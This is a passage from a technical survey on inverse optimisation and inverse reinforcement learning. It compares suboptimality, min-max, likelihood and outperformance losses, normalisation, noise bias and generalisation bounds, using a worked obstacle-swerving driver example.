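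This risk is zero if the expert is hard-optimal for $r_\theta$ and positive otherwise. It is convex because each policy's expected reward is linear in $\theta$ and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Its slope is the best policy's expected feature totals minus the expert's. To lower the risk, a learner can find the best policy under the current weights and shift weight towards the features that the expert collects more of than that policy does.

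### Objectives inferred from single decisions

Much of the theory of this loss comes from inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers an optimisation problem's objective, constraints or both from observed decisions. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the field and gives route choices, electricity use and medical treatments as typical data. Each observation is usually one decision in a known context, such as the day's weather or prices, so the horizon is $T=1$. Chan and colleagues call a problem classical if the learner considers only objectives that make every observed decision exactly optimal, and data-driven if the learner minimises a loss instead.

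Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, proposed the suboptimality loss as a substitute for the more obvious squared distance from the observed decision to the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate objective. The distance is the right measure for predicting decisions, but minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. The suboptimality loss is convex whenever the objective is linear in its parameters.

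The two losses are related only if the objective is curved. If the objective has curvature at least $\gamma$ in the decision, the suboptimality loss is at least $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance, so a small loss implies that the decisions are close. A linear objective has $\gamma=0$, so the inequality gives no information.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues list three reasons why no candidate objective may fit the data. The class may lack the agent's true objective, the observations may contain measurement errors, or the agent may settle for decisions that are good enough. For the last case, they define the bounded-rationality loss, $\max\{\ell-\delta,0\}$, where $\ell$ is the suboptimality loss, so shortfalls up to $\delta$ incur zero loss. A learner that does not know $\delta$ can search for the smallest value that gives every observation zero loss. In the swerve example with $\theta=1$,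 a left swerve falls short of the best action by 2, so $\delta$ must be 2. Driving straight falls short by only 1, so the fitted model gives zero loss to every action, including the collision that the expert always avoids.

### Why the zero reward wins

Under the reward $\theta a$, the best policy in the swerve example earns $|\theta|$ and the expert earns 0 on average, so $L(\theta)=|\theta|$. The minimiser is $\theta=0$, which gives every action the same reward.

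The even split between left and right is not to blame. A driver who goes right on 80% of trips and left on 20% earns $0.6\,\theta$ on average, so the risk is

$$L(\theta)=|\theta|-0.6\,\theta.$$

This equals $0.4\,\theta$ for positive $\theta$ and $1.6\,|\theta|$ for negative $\theta$. The minimum is again at zero, although this driver clearly favours the right.

The reason is that doubling $\theta$ doubles the risk, while the zero reward always has risk zero. If some non-zero $\theta$ fits perfectly, so do all its positive multiples, and all of them tie with the zero reward. Under misspecification, no non-zero $\theta$ fits perfectly, so the unique minimiser is the zero reward, which is useless as an estimate. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that classical methods with linear objectives also return trivial solutions such as the zero vector when no objective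 makes the given decision optimal. Switching to the distance loss does not help, because every decision is optimal under the zero reward, so the distance to the nearest optimal one is zero.

The standard remedy is normalisation, which fixes the scale of $\theta$ in advance. With $|\theta|=1$, the driver who goes right on 80% of trips has risk 0.4 at $\theta=1$ and 1.6 at $\theta=-1$, so the learner recovers the correct sign. For the evenly split expert, both signs have risk 1, as they should, because the data support both equally.

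Normalisation usually makes the problem non-convex. With several features, the weight vectors of length 1 form the surface of a ball, which is not a convex set because the midpoint of two points on it lies inside the ball. A convex risk can have several local minima on this surface. The learner can keep the problem convex by requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1, or by fixing one weight at 1, but each choice assumes part of the answer. In the swerve example, fixing $\theta=1$ would decide the only open question before the learner saw any data. As a compromise, the learner can require the largest absolute value among the $d$ weights to be 1. The allowed vectors then form the surface of a cube with $2d$ flat faces, so the learner can solve one convex problem per face and keep the best result.

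If some reward fits perfectly, all these normalisations leave it with risk zero as long as they admit some multiple of it. If none does, they can disagree. Take a driver who goes left on 12% of trips, straight on 20% and right on 68%, and a learner with the rewards $\theta a+\kappa|a|$. Two candidates compete:

| Reward, up to scale | Left, straight, right | Risk if the largest weight is 1 | Risk if the weight vector has length 1 |
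|---|---|---|---|
| \|a\| | 1, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| a − \|a\| | −2, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Under the first normalisation, the learner infers that the driver wants to avoid the obstacle. Under the second, it infers from the same demonstrations that the driver dislikes going left and does not mind hitting the obstacle.

### Noise in the record

A different problem arises when decisions are recorded with noise. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, distinguish two properties an estimator should have. It is risk consistent if its prediction error, measured by squared distance, approaches the lowest value in the class as data accumulate. It is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameter when there is one. They prove that two earlier convex methods, which minimise violations of optimality conditions, have neither property. Those methods measure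 error by suboptimality, although the noise is in the decisions.

A small calculation shows the effect for the suboptimality loss. Suppose a driver facing a bend of sharpness $u$ chooses the steering $a$ that maximises $ua-\tfrac12\theta a^2$, where $\theta$ is the driver's dislike of sharp steering. The best choice is $a=u/\theta$. If the log records $y$, the suboptimality loss works out as

$$\frac{\theta}{2}\Big(y-\frac{u}{\theta}\Big)^2.$$

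Let the true value be $\theta=1$, let $u^2$ average 1, and let the log add independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The population risk is then $\tfrac{\theta}{2}\big[(1-1/\theta)^2+1\big]$. It is smallest at $\theta=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, and a driver with that parameter would steer 41% too sharply. The factor $\theta$ in front reduces the loss from every error when $\theta$ is small, and more data do not remove this bias. The squared distance does not have that factor, and its minimum is at the true value.

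The bias arises only when the reward is curved in the decision. If the reward is linear, mean-zero noise cancels in expectation, so the population risk is the same as without noise.

Aswani and colleagues minimise the squared distance directly, which is consistent under their conditions but NP-hard. Grid search works for at most four or five parameters. For larger problems, they smooth the recorded decisions across similar contexts, then fit an objective to the results. In one test, they generated decisions from a square-root rule that no objective in the learner's class reproduces. Excluding the error that noise makes unavoidable, the smoothing method's error fell from 0.42 to 0.07 as the sample grew from 10 to 1,000, while the error of one of the two inconsistent methods rose from 0.36 to 0.52. They also fitted a trade-off between comfort and energy use to thermostat settings from a building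 in Berkeley. With ten observations, grid search had a prediction error of 1.37 on held-out data, while neither older method got below 2.2 even with 1,000.

When no objective fits, there is no true parameter to recover. With enough data, minimising the average suboptimality loss still leads to the parameter with the lowest expected suboptimality, but that parameter need not be the best at predicting decisions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that an observer facing measurement noise wants to predict the clean decision behind it, whereas an observer of a boundedly rational agent wants to predict the imperfect decision the agent will actually make. The swerve expert's left turns are part of how it drives, so a learner that filtered them out as errors would misdescribe the driver.

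### Guarantees for fresh decisions

*Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming* (Kitaoka, 2025) bounds the loss on new decisions for problems such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The analysis assumes that the weights lie in a bounded convex set and that one true set of weights and constraints generated every observed decision. With $d$ weights and $n$ observations, the bound on the learned objective's expected suboptimality loss is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

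Bounds of this kind usually rest on the largest gap $\Delta$ between average and expected loss anywhere in the class, which shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Since the learner picks the candidate $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss,

$$L(\hat\theta)\le L(\theta^*)+2\Delta.$$

The argument uses the true objective only in its last step, to get $L(\theta^*)=0$. If there is no true objective, the inequality still bounds the excess risk, but $L(\theta^*)$ need not be zero.

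Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, prove a faster rate by making fuller use of the true objective. They assume that in every context the expert takes the unique best action under some $\theta^*$. Each demonstration then rules out all the weights under which another action would have been better. The learner normalises $\theta$ to exclude zero and picks a weight vector from the consistency set, which contains the weights that survive every demonstration. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the chance that the expert's action in a new context is not optimal under the learned weights is at most

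$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(d+\log\frac1\rho\Big),$$

provided $n$ exceeds $2(d+\log(1/\rho))$. With 10 weights, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is 2.6%.

A driver with a single threshold shows where the $1/n$ comes from. Suppose the driver goes right whenever the right gap is at least $c$ metres wider than the left. After $n$ trips, the learner knows that $c$ lies between two neighbouring recorded differences in width. It can err on a new trip only if the new difference falls between those two values, which happens with probability about $2/n$ on average.

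This guarantee can be uninformative when actions tie, because a weight vector that makes many actions equally good counts as correct whenever the expert's action is among them. Fatemi and colleagues therefore study a second estimator, which requires the demonstrated action to beat every alternative by a margin. If the consistency set has an interior, the same bound applies to the chance that the learned weights fail to single out the expert's action. They prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, errors fell roughly as $1/n$, and the margin estimator did best.

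If no objective fits, the argument fails at its first step, because the consistency set can be empty. In the swerve example, a right swerve is optimal only for $\theta\ge0$ and a left swerve only for $\theta\le0$. As soon as the log contains one of each, only $\theta=0$ survives, and the normalisation has already excluded it. The chance that ten trips all go the same way is 1 in 512. The threshold driver runs into the same trouble after choosing the wrong side on a few trips at random. No value of $c$ then fits them all, so the learner has to compare error counts, which fluctuate by chance, and without further assumptions the guaranteed rate drops back to about $1/\sqrt n$. Fatemi and colleagues name noisy data as an important next step. (An entropy bonus gives the risk curvature, which makes faster rates possible again.)

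One guarantee holds even if the class doesn't contain a true objective. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues choose the candidate with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions close to the observed sample. If this neighbourhood is large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss for new data. In the basic version, halving the neighbourhood's radius while keeping the same confidence takes about 1,000 times as many observations when contexts and decisions together have ten dimensions. The guarantee also holds for the zero reward, whose loss is zero under every distribution, so the learner still has to normalise the reward.

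### Adding a penalty to the decision problem

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, subtract a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(a)$ from the reward, for example with $\Omega(a)$ equal to half the squared length of the decision, and then compute the suboptimality loss of the penalised problem. The result is a Fenchel–Young loss, a type first designed for tasks such as classification and ranking. The penalty makes the best decision unique, and $\lambda$ sets a scale, so doubling $\theta$ no longer just doubles the risk. For a reward $\theta a$, the gradient of the loss is the predicted decision minus the observed one, so ordinary gradient descent works.

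Suppose the driver can choose any steering $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, with $\Omega(a)=a^2/2$. For $|\theta|\le\lambda$ the best steering is $\theta/\lambda$, and the driver who goes right on 80% of trips has the risk

$$L_\lambda(\theta)=\frac{\theta^2}{2\lambda}-0.6\,\theta+\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The minimum is at $\theta=0.6\lambda$, which has the correct sign without any normalisation. But the predicted steering is 0.6, which is the average of the recorded swerves and an angle this driver never uses. For the evenly split expert, the minimiser is $\theta=0$ and the predicted steering is 0, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. The zero reward is now the best fit for a model that can predict only one angle, rather than an artefact of scale. If the learner instead chooses action probabilities and uses negative entropy as the penalty, the same construction gives the entropy-regularised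 loss.

Li and colleagues bound the squared distance between the learned and the true optimal decisions by two terms. One is the error that the penalty introduces, which vanishes as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the other is the excess risk multiplied by $4/\lambda$, which grows. The theory assumes that the observed decisions are optimal ones plus mean-zero noise, so it does not cover an expert whom no reward fits. For the finite-sample version, they also assume that in each context some parameter makes the penalised solution equal the average observed decision, which they concede could be a strong assumption.

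In one of their simulations, three older methods, including the suboptimality loss, drove the weights towards zero. The suboptimality loss still got every sign right and so produced perfect decisions, while the other two made large errors. Simple normalisations, such as fixing the sum of the weights or the first weight, helped little. Li and colleagues also tested the methods on Uber travel times for 93 road links in Los Angeles. They computed the shortest route for each recorded set of travel times and tried to recover these routes from 12 features, such as wind speed and visibility. On two years of data, the Fenchel–Young loss had a relative regret of 0.84%, compared with 30% for the suboptimality loss and 3.3% for the next best method. It ran in 11 seconds, compared with 256 seconds for the fastest of the other methods.

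### Outperforming the expert

Kitaoka drops the goal of explaining the observed decisions. The 2026 paper describes each decision by a vector $x$ whose components are all better when larger, and looks for weights whose best decision is at least as good as the observed one in every component. For an observed decision $x'$, the outperformance loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x')=\max_{x}\,\langle\theta,x\rangle-\max_{x\ge x'}\langle\theta,x\rangle,$$

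where both maxima run over feasible decisions and the second considers only those that match or beat $x'$ in every component. The suboptimality loss has $\langle\theta,x'\rangle$ in place of the second maximum. If an agent has a sensible objective but executes it carelessly, the suboptimality loss leads to compromise weights that partly fit the carelessness, while the outperformance loss can still be zero at the true weights. It is not convex, however, so an optimiser can get stuck.

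The guarantee also doesn't require the expert to be optimal. Kitaoka assumes only that some weights have a unique best decision that outperforms the agent's in every context. Suppose the learned weights achieve this on all $n$ observations. If the number of solutions a solver might return in each context stays fixed, the probability that the weights fail in a new context is of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors. For integer problems that number can grow exponentially with $d$, and the bound then contains a term of order $d^2/n$.

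Kitaoka took optimal solutions of a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable load within a limit, and lowered each component by 1 with probability 0.2. With 20 components and the simplest optimiser, the outperformance loss led to weights that matched or beat all 20 observed decisions in 98% of runs, against 16% for the suboptimality loss. With 100 components, the figures were 76% and 0%. Across five problems and three optimisers, the outperformance loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was one optimiser on the knapsack problem, where it did better in 75 runs and worse in 148. All these scores were measured on the observed decisions, not on new ones.

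A decision can be suboptimal under every choice of weights even when no alternative is at least as good on every count. Suppose a driver can choose among three routes that score $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$ on speed and comfort, and takes the last. Neither of the other routes is at least as good on both counts. Yet for any non-negative weights that sum to 1, the better of the two has a weighted score at least $\tfrac12$ higher than that of $(1,1)$, so the suboptimality loss is at least $\tfrac12$. By contrast, Kitaoka proves that for one family of discrete problems, equal weights bring the loss to zero whatever the agent did.

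The method also requires the designer to know in advance which direction is better for each component. In the swerve example, if the designer declares that right is better than left, $\theta=1$ has zero outperformance loss for every driver, including one who always goes left.

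## Two empirical risks and their population counterparts

Without an entropy bonus, the zero reward has a suboptimality loss of zero whatever the expert does, so the learner has to normalise. With the bonus ($\beta>0$), the soft-optimal policy for the zero reward chooses all actions with equal probability. Most experts don't act this way, so the zero reward has a positive loss for them.

### The min-max risk and the likelihood risk

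For a reward $r$, write $\pi_r$ for the soft-optimal policy and

$$J^*(r)=\max_\pi\big\{\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle+\beta H(\pi)\big\}$$

for the value it attains. In *Fast Rates*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the min-max loss, which subtracts from this value the reward that the expert collected on one trajectory:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{MM}}(r;\tau)=J^*(r)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The name refers to the learner's task of minimising, over rewards, a quantity that contains a maximum over policies. The loss omits the expert's entropy bonus. This bonus is the same for every candidate reward, so omitting it does not change which reward is best, but a perfect fit then has a population risk of $\beta H(\pi^{\mathrm E})$ rather than zero.

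The likelihood loss ignores the reward collected and asks how probable the expert's actions were under the soft-optimal policy:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{ML}}(r;\tau)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_{r,t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This is the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning, with the search restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. As before, $L$ denotes the population risk.

When rewards are linear in features, the min-max risk depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature totals. Its gradient is the optimal policy's expected feature totals minus that average, as in the case without entropy, so the two are equal at any minimum in the interior of the parameter set. Gleave and Toyer reach the same problem by starting from this equality. They maximise entropy over the policies that satisfy it, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the equality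 constraints.

Gleave and Toyer also present this method as maximum likelihood estimation, and *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two as equivalent for linear rewards and sufficiently long trajectories. The equivalence is exact for the population risks at any trajectory length, but it can fail for a finite sample, as a short calculation shows.

### The return decomposition

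Let $V_t$ and $Q_t$ be the soft values from the backward pass for the reward $r$. The formula for the soft-optimal policy gives $-\beta\log\pi_{r,t}(a_t\mid s_t)=V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t)$. Substituting the definition of $Q_t$ turns this into

$$-\beta\log\pi_{r,t}(a_t\mid s_t)=V_t(s_t)-r_t(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The last term is the value that the driver could expect after the action. The value of the state that actually followed differs from it by

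$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big],$$

which is positive when the environment was kinder than average and negative when it was less kind. In terms of $\delta_t$, each step reads

$$-\beta\log\pi_{r,t}(a_t\mid s_t)=V_t(s_t)-V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-r_t(s_t,a_t)+\delta_t.$$

Summed over the trajectory, the values cancel in pairs and leave only $V_1(s_1)$. The optimal value $J^*(r)$ is the average of $V_1(s_1)$ over starting states, so $V_1(s_1)=J^*(r)+\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ measures luck in the starting state. There is no luck after the final action. Hence, for every trajectory and every bounded reward,

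$$\beta\,\ell^{\mathrm{ML}}(r;\tau)=\ell^{\mathrm{MM}}(r;\tau)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t.$$

Given the current state and action, the next state comes from the transition law, whoever chose the action. The expected value of $\delta_t$ is therefore zero under any expert, good or bad, and taking expectations gives

$$L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r)=\beta\,L^{\mathrm{ML}}(r).$$

With unlimited data, a learner that minimises regret-like shortfalls in reward and a learner that maximises likelihood choose the same policy.

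### What luck does to a finite sample

On $n$ recorded trajectories the luck terms generally do not cancel exactly, so the two empirical risks differ by the average luck in the record, which for a fixed reward is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, however, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the two risks agree up to the factor $\beta$. The swerve example has a single state and a single decision, so both risks give $\hat\theta\approx0.305\beta$ for six right swerves and four left ones.

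Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which this difference changes the shape of the problem. In a driving version of their example, a car starts in lane $x$ and the driver makes two decisions, each between actions $a$ and $b$. At the first decision, $a$ always takes the car to lane $y$, while $b$ leaves it in $x$ or takes it to $y$ with probability one half each. Neither action gives a reward at this step. At the second decision, $a$ gives a reward of $\theta_x$ in lane $x$ or $\theta_y$ in lane $y$, and $b$ gives none. The entropy weight is $\beta=1$, and the record contains one trip, on which the driver chose $b$, landed in $y$ and then chose $a$.

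The soft values at the second decision are $V_2(x)=\log(1+e^{\theta_x})$ and $V_2(y)=\log(1+e^{\theta_y})$. At the first, choosing $a$ is worth $V_2(y)$ and choosing $b$ is worth the average of $V_2(x)$ and $V_2(y)$. The luck on the recorded trip is thus $\tfrac12\big(V_2(y)-V_2(x)\big)$, and the likelihood loss is

$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{\frac12(V_2(y)-V_2(x))}\Big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta_y}\big).$$

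Two parameter vectors and the point halfway between them give the following values.

| (θx, θy) | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.2919 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.4802 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.6431 |

A convex function's value at a midpoint is never above the average of its two end values. Quasiconvexity is weaker, requiring only that the midpoint value not exceed the larger end value. The likelihood loss fails even this condition, since its midpoint value of 1.6431 exceeds the larger end value of 1.4802. The loss therefore rises before it falls between the two ends, so a learner that reduces it in small steps is not guaranteed to reach the best parameter.

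The min-max risk is convex on every sample, because each policy's regularised return is linear in the reward, $J^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, and subtracting the observed reward adds only a linear term. The likelihood risk adds the luck terms, each of which is one convex function minus an average of others, so it need not be convex. Only random transitions can make it non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the start is random but everything afterwards is deterministic, the likelihood risk equals the min-max risk computed for the observed starting states, and is therefore convex.

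The two losses can also lead to opposite readings of the same trip. With $\theta=(0,20)$, the min-max loss is about 0.0001 because the driver reached $y$ and chose $a$ there, which earns 20. The likelihood loss is 9.65 because the soft-optimal policy for this reward almost always chooses $a$ first, which leads to $y$ for certain, whereas the driver chose $b$. With $\theta=(20,5)$, the min-max loss is 7.50 and the likelihood loss is 0.007. On this reading, the driver chose $b$ in the hope of staying in $x$ and was unlucky. One more trip on which $b$ leads to $x$ would contribute luck of the opposite sign and cancel the first trip's luck, whatever the parameters.

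Random transitions create another difficulty for the min-max risk. Consider a reward that gives $-c$ for choosing $a$ at the first decision and $-c/2$ for choosing $b$, then $+c$ if the car is in lane $y$. Its expected total is zero under every policy, so it is trivial in the sense of potential shaping, and adding it to another reward never changes the soft-optimal policy. But its total on the recorded trip was $-c/2+c=c/2$. If the reward class includes this term, the learner can lower its empirical min-max risk without limit by raising $c$, without changing the policy. A cap on the parameter's length limits this, but the learner then uses part of the allowed length on a reward that has no effect.

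*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by projecting the parameter onto the directions that affect the policy before computing the min-max loss, so sampling noise cannot move the estimate along the other directions. Under deterministic dynamics the projection does not change the loss, because a trivial reward then gives every trajectory the same total reward. The likelihood risk depends on the reward only through the policy, so it avoids this drift without a projection.

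The two risks are also equal for cloning. A learner that searches a policy class directly is, as already noted, searching rewards of the form $\beta\log\pi$. For those rewards the backward pass gives $V_t=0$ in every state, so all the $\delta_t$ vanish, even when transitions are random.

### Excess risk as excess divergence

The population likelihood risk is the KL divergence from the expert's trajectory law to the learner's, plus the expert's entropy. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives

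$$L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_r}\big)+\beta\,H(\pi^{\mathrm E}).$$

If the expert's entropy is finite, it cancels when we subtract the lowest risk in the reward class $\mathcal R$:

$$L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r)-\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r')=\beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_r}\big)-\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_{r'}}\big)\Big).$$

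The derivation uses the expert only as the distribution to average over, so the identity holds whether or not any reward in the class fits the expert. The second infimum on the right is the misspecification floor. If the excess min-max risk is guaranteed to fall at some rate, the divergence is therefore guaranteed to approach this floor at the same rate.

Moving the entropy to the other side gives another reading. For every reward,

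$$J^*(r)-\big(\langle r,\mu^{\mathrm E}\rangle+\beta H(\pi^{\mathrm E})\big)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_r}\big).$$

The left side is how far the expert's return falls short of the best attainable return, with the entropy bonus included in both. An expert who falls short by $0.01\beta$ is within a divergence of 0.01 of the soft-optimal policy. Without the bonus, a small shortfall would not show that the expert is close to a given optimal policy, because many different policies can be optimal, as with the drivers for $|a|$.

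For the swerve expert with $\beta=1$ and rewards $\theta a$, the expert's average action is zero, so the population risk is just

$$L^{\mathrm{MM}}(\theta)=\log\big(e^{-\theta}+1+e^{\theta}\big).$$

Its slope is the average action of $\pi_\theta$, which is zero only at $\theta^*=0$, so the uniform policy fits best. That policy's risk is $\log3\approx1.099$, which exceeds the expert's entropy of $\log2$ by the floor, $\log1.5\approx0.405$.

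At $\theta=1$ the risk is 1.408, an excess of 0.309. The divergence from the expert to the policy $(0.09,0.24,0.67)$ is 0.714, which is indeed the floor plus 0.309. The same 0.309 is also the divergence from the *uniform* policy to the policy at $\theta=1$. This is no coincidence. For linear rewards with the best-fitting parameter $\theta^*$ inside the parameter set, the feature totals match at $\theta^*$ and the divergences add up like squared sides of a right triangle:

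$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_\theta}\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi_{\theta^*}}\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi_{\theta^*}},\mathbb P^{\pi_\theta}\big).$$

Under misspecification, then, the excess risk measures how far the learner is from the best policy in the class, not from the expert.

The entropy bonus fixes the problem that made normalisation necessary. For the driver who goes right on 80% of trips and left on 20%, the suboptimality loss without entropy led to the zero reward. The min-max risk with $\beta=1$ is instead minimised at $\theta^*\approx1.06$, where $\pi_\theta$ has an average action of 0.6, so the learner recovers the driver's preference for the right. The fit is still poor. The policy at $\theta^*$ goes left, straight and right with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.24 and 0.68, and the floor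 is 0.306.

For a general $\beta$, the evenly split expert has the risk $\beta\log(e^{-\theta/\beta}+1+e^{\theta/\beta})$, which lies between $|\theta|$ and $|\theta|+\beta\log3$. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches $|\theta|$, the risk without entropy. For every $\beta$, the minimiser is $\theta=0$ and the floor in KL divergence is 0.405, but the corresponding floor in min-max risk is $0.405\,\beta$, which goes to zero with $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, the min-max risk can therefore be close to its value for a perfect fit even though the fit is bad, so comparisons across values of $\beta$ should first divide each risk by its $\beta$.

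### Known dynamics and finite entropy

Evaluating $J^*(r)$ requires solving the decision process, with a known transition law or a simulator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a way to avoid solving it completely for every candidate reward, by treating the problem as a game in which one player adjusts the reward by gradient steps and the other improves a policy for the current reward. A player's regret is how much better the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. If both players' average regret over $K$ rounds falls like $1/\sqrt K$, the average of the $K$ rewards comes within order $1/\sqrt K$ of the lowest empirical risk. This result requires a convex reward class and a reinforcement learning method with such a regret guarantee for the policy player. Such methods exist for finite problems and for some with linear structure.

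A wrong transition law introduces an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. Suppose that in the two-lane example $b$ leads to $y$ with probability 0.6, but the learner's model has 0.5. At $\theta=(2,4)$ the values of the lanes differ by 1.89, so the average "luck" per choice of $b$ is $0.1\times1.89\approx0.19$ instead of the zero assumed in the derivation. The min-max risk then no longer equals the likelihood risk, even in expectation. The likelihood risk still measures the divergence from the expert to whichever policy the learner computed, because the real environment cancels from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, and the mistaken model only changes which policies the learner considers.

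The other requirement, that the expert's entropy be finite, always holds when there are finitely many actions, because $H(\pi^{\mathrm E})$ lies between zero and $T$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. With continuous actions, the entropy of a density can be negative, and a deterministic expert has entropy $-\infty$.

Let the driver choose any steering angle between $-1$ and $1$ and always steer at exactly 0.6. For the rewards $\theta a$ with $\beta=1$, the min-max risk is

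$$L^{\mathrm{MM}}(\theta)=\log\frac{2\sinh\theta}{\theta}-0.6\,\theta,$$

with $\log 2$ as its value at $\theta=0$. The minimum, about 0.076, is at $\theta^*\approx2.40$, where the soft-optimal policy steers at 0.6 on average. Nothing is wrong with this estimate. But every soft-optimal policy spreads its probability over a continuum of angles and gives the single angle 0.6 probability zero, so the divergence from the expert is infinite for every $\theta$. The excess divergence becomes infinity minus infinity, and the identity says nothing.

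If the driver's angle is uniform on a window of width $w$ around 0.6, the floor is $0.076-\log w$. This is 3.99 for $w=0.02$ and 8.59 for $w=0.0002$, although $\theta^*$ and the excess risk of every other parameter are the same in both cases. A large floor can therefore result from an angle that varies little rather than from a bad reward class. Even as $w \to 0$, the divergence from the best-fitting policy to the learner's policy remains finite and equals the excess min-max risk divided by $\beta$.

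### A risk for unknown dynamics

A learner may have only a log of states, actions and next states, with no simulator. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) proposes a risk for this case. The process never ends, a discount factor $\gamma<1$ shrinks later rewards, and $\beta=1$. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. There, the agent maximises reward plus a random taste for each action, and with a suitable distribution of tastes, its choice probabilities are exactly the soft-optimal ones.

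Kang and colleagues fit the function $Q(s,a)$ directly and compute $V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ from it. The likelihood of the actions determines the differences between the $Q$-values in a state but not their common level. To fix the level, they assume that in each state the learner knows the reward of one "anchor" action $a_s$. The population risk is

$$\mathbb E\Big[V_Q(s)-Q(s,a)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s]-Q(s,a_s)\big)^2\Big].$$

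The first two terms are the negative log-likelihood. The squared term is the Bellman error, the amount by which $Q$ fails to satisfy the Bellman equation at the anchor action. Once $Q$ is known, the reward of any other action follows from $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]$.

Kang and colleagues prove that if the expert is soft-optimal, minimising this risk recovers the true $Q$ and reward in every state the expert reaches. Under this assumption, some $Q$ minimises both the likelihood part and the Bellman part, so any minimiser of their sum must also minimise both, and their relative weight does not matter.

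This theorem does not cover the swerve expert. If going straight is the anchor action, the indicator is always zero because the expert never goes straight, so the squared term vanishes. Choosing a swerve as the anchor restores the term, but then no bounded $Q$ minimises the likelihood part.

A restricted class of functions can cause trouble even with a soft-optimal expert, and for their convergence analysis Kang and colleagues also assume that the class contains the true $Q$. The driver with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 is soft-optimal for the reward $a$. Suppose the learner knows that going straight earns 0, but considers only functions of the form $Q(a)=\theta(a+1)$. The likelihood is highest at $\theta=1$, which reproduces the driver exactly, while the Bellman error is smallest at $\theta=0$. The sum of the negative log-likelihood and the Bellman error is smallest at about $\theta=0.51$,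 and doubling the weight of the Bellman error moves the minimiser to 0.35. The minimiser is now a compromise that depends on an arbitrary weight, and its excess risk no longer equals an excess divergence from the expert.

Random transitions also cause more trouble here than in the likelihood risk. The learner cannot compute the expected next value without the transition law, so the obvious substitute is the value of the next state in the log. This adds $\gamma\delta$ to the Bellman error, where $\delta$ is the same kind of luck term as before. The risk squares this error, so the variance of $\gamma\delta$ remains however long the log is, whereas luck enters the return decomposition linearly and averages out as data accumulate. Kang and colleagues remove the variance by training a second function to predict the next value from the current state and action, then subtracting its squared prediction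 error. The learner alternates between updating this function and updating $Q$. With deterministic transitions, $\delta$ is zero and a single minimisation suffices.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then reconstructs a reward by least squares. Its bound on the policy's excess KL divergence depends on the richness of the policy class. Because the policy is fitted before the reward, errors in the reward equation cannot move the fitted policy away from the expert's.

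## How fast the excess risk falls

Let $\phi^{\mathrm E}$ be the expert's expected feature totals and $\hat\phi$ their average over the $n$ demonstrations. For linear rewards, the population and empirical min-max risks are then

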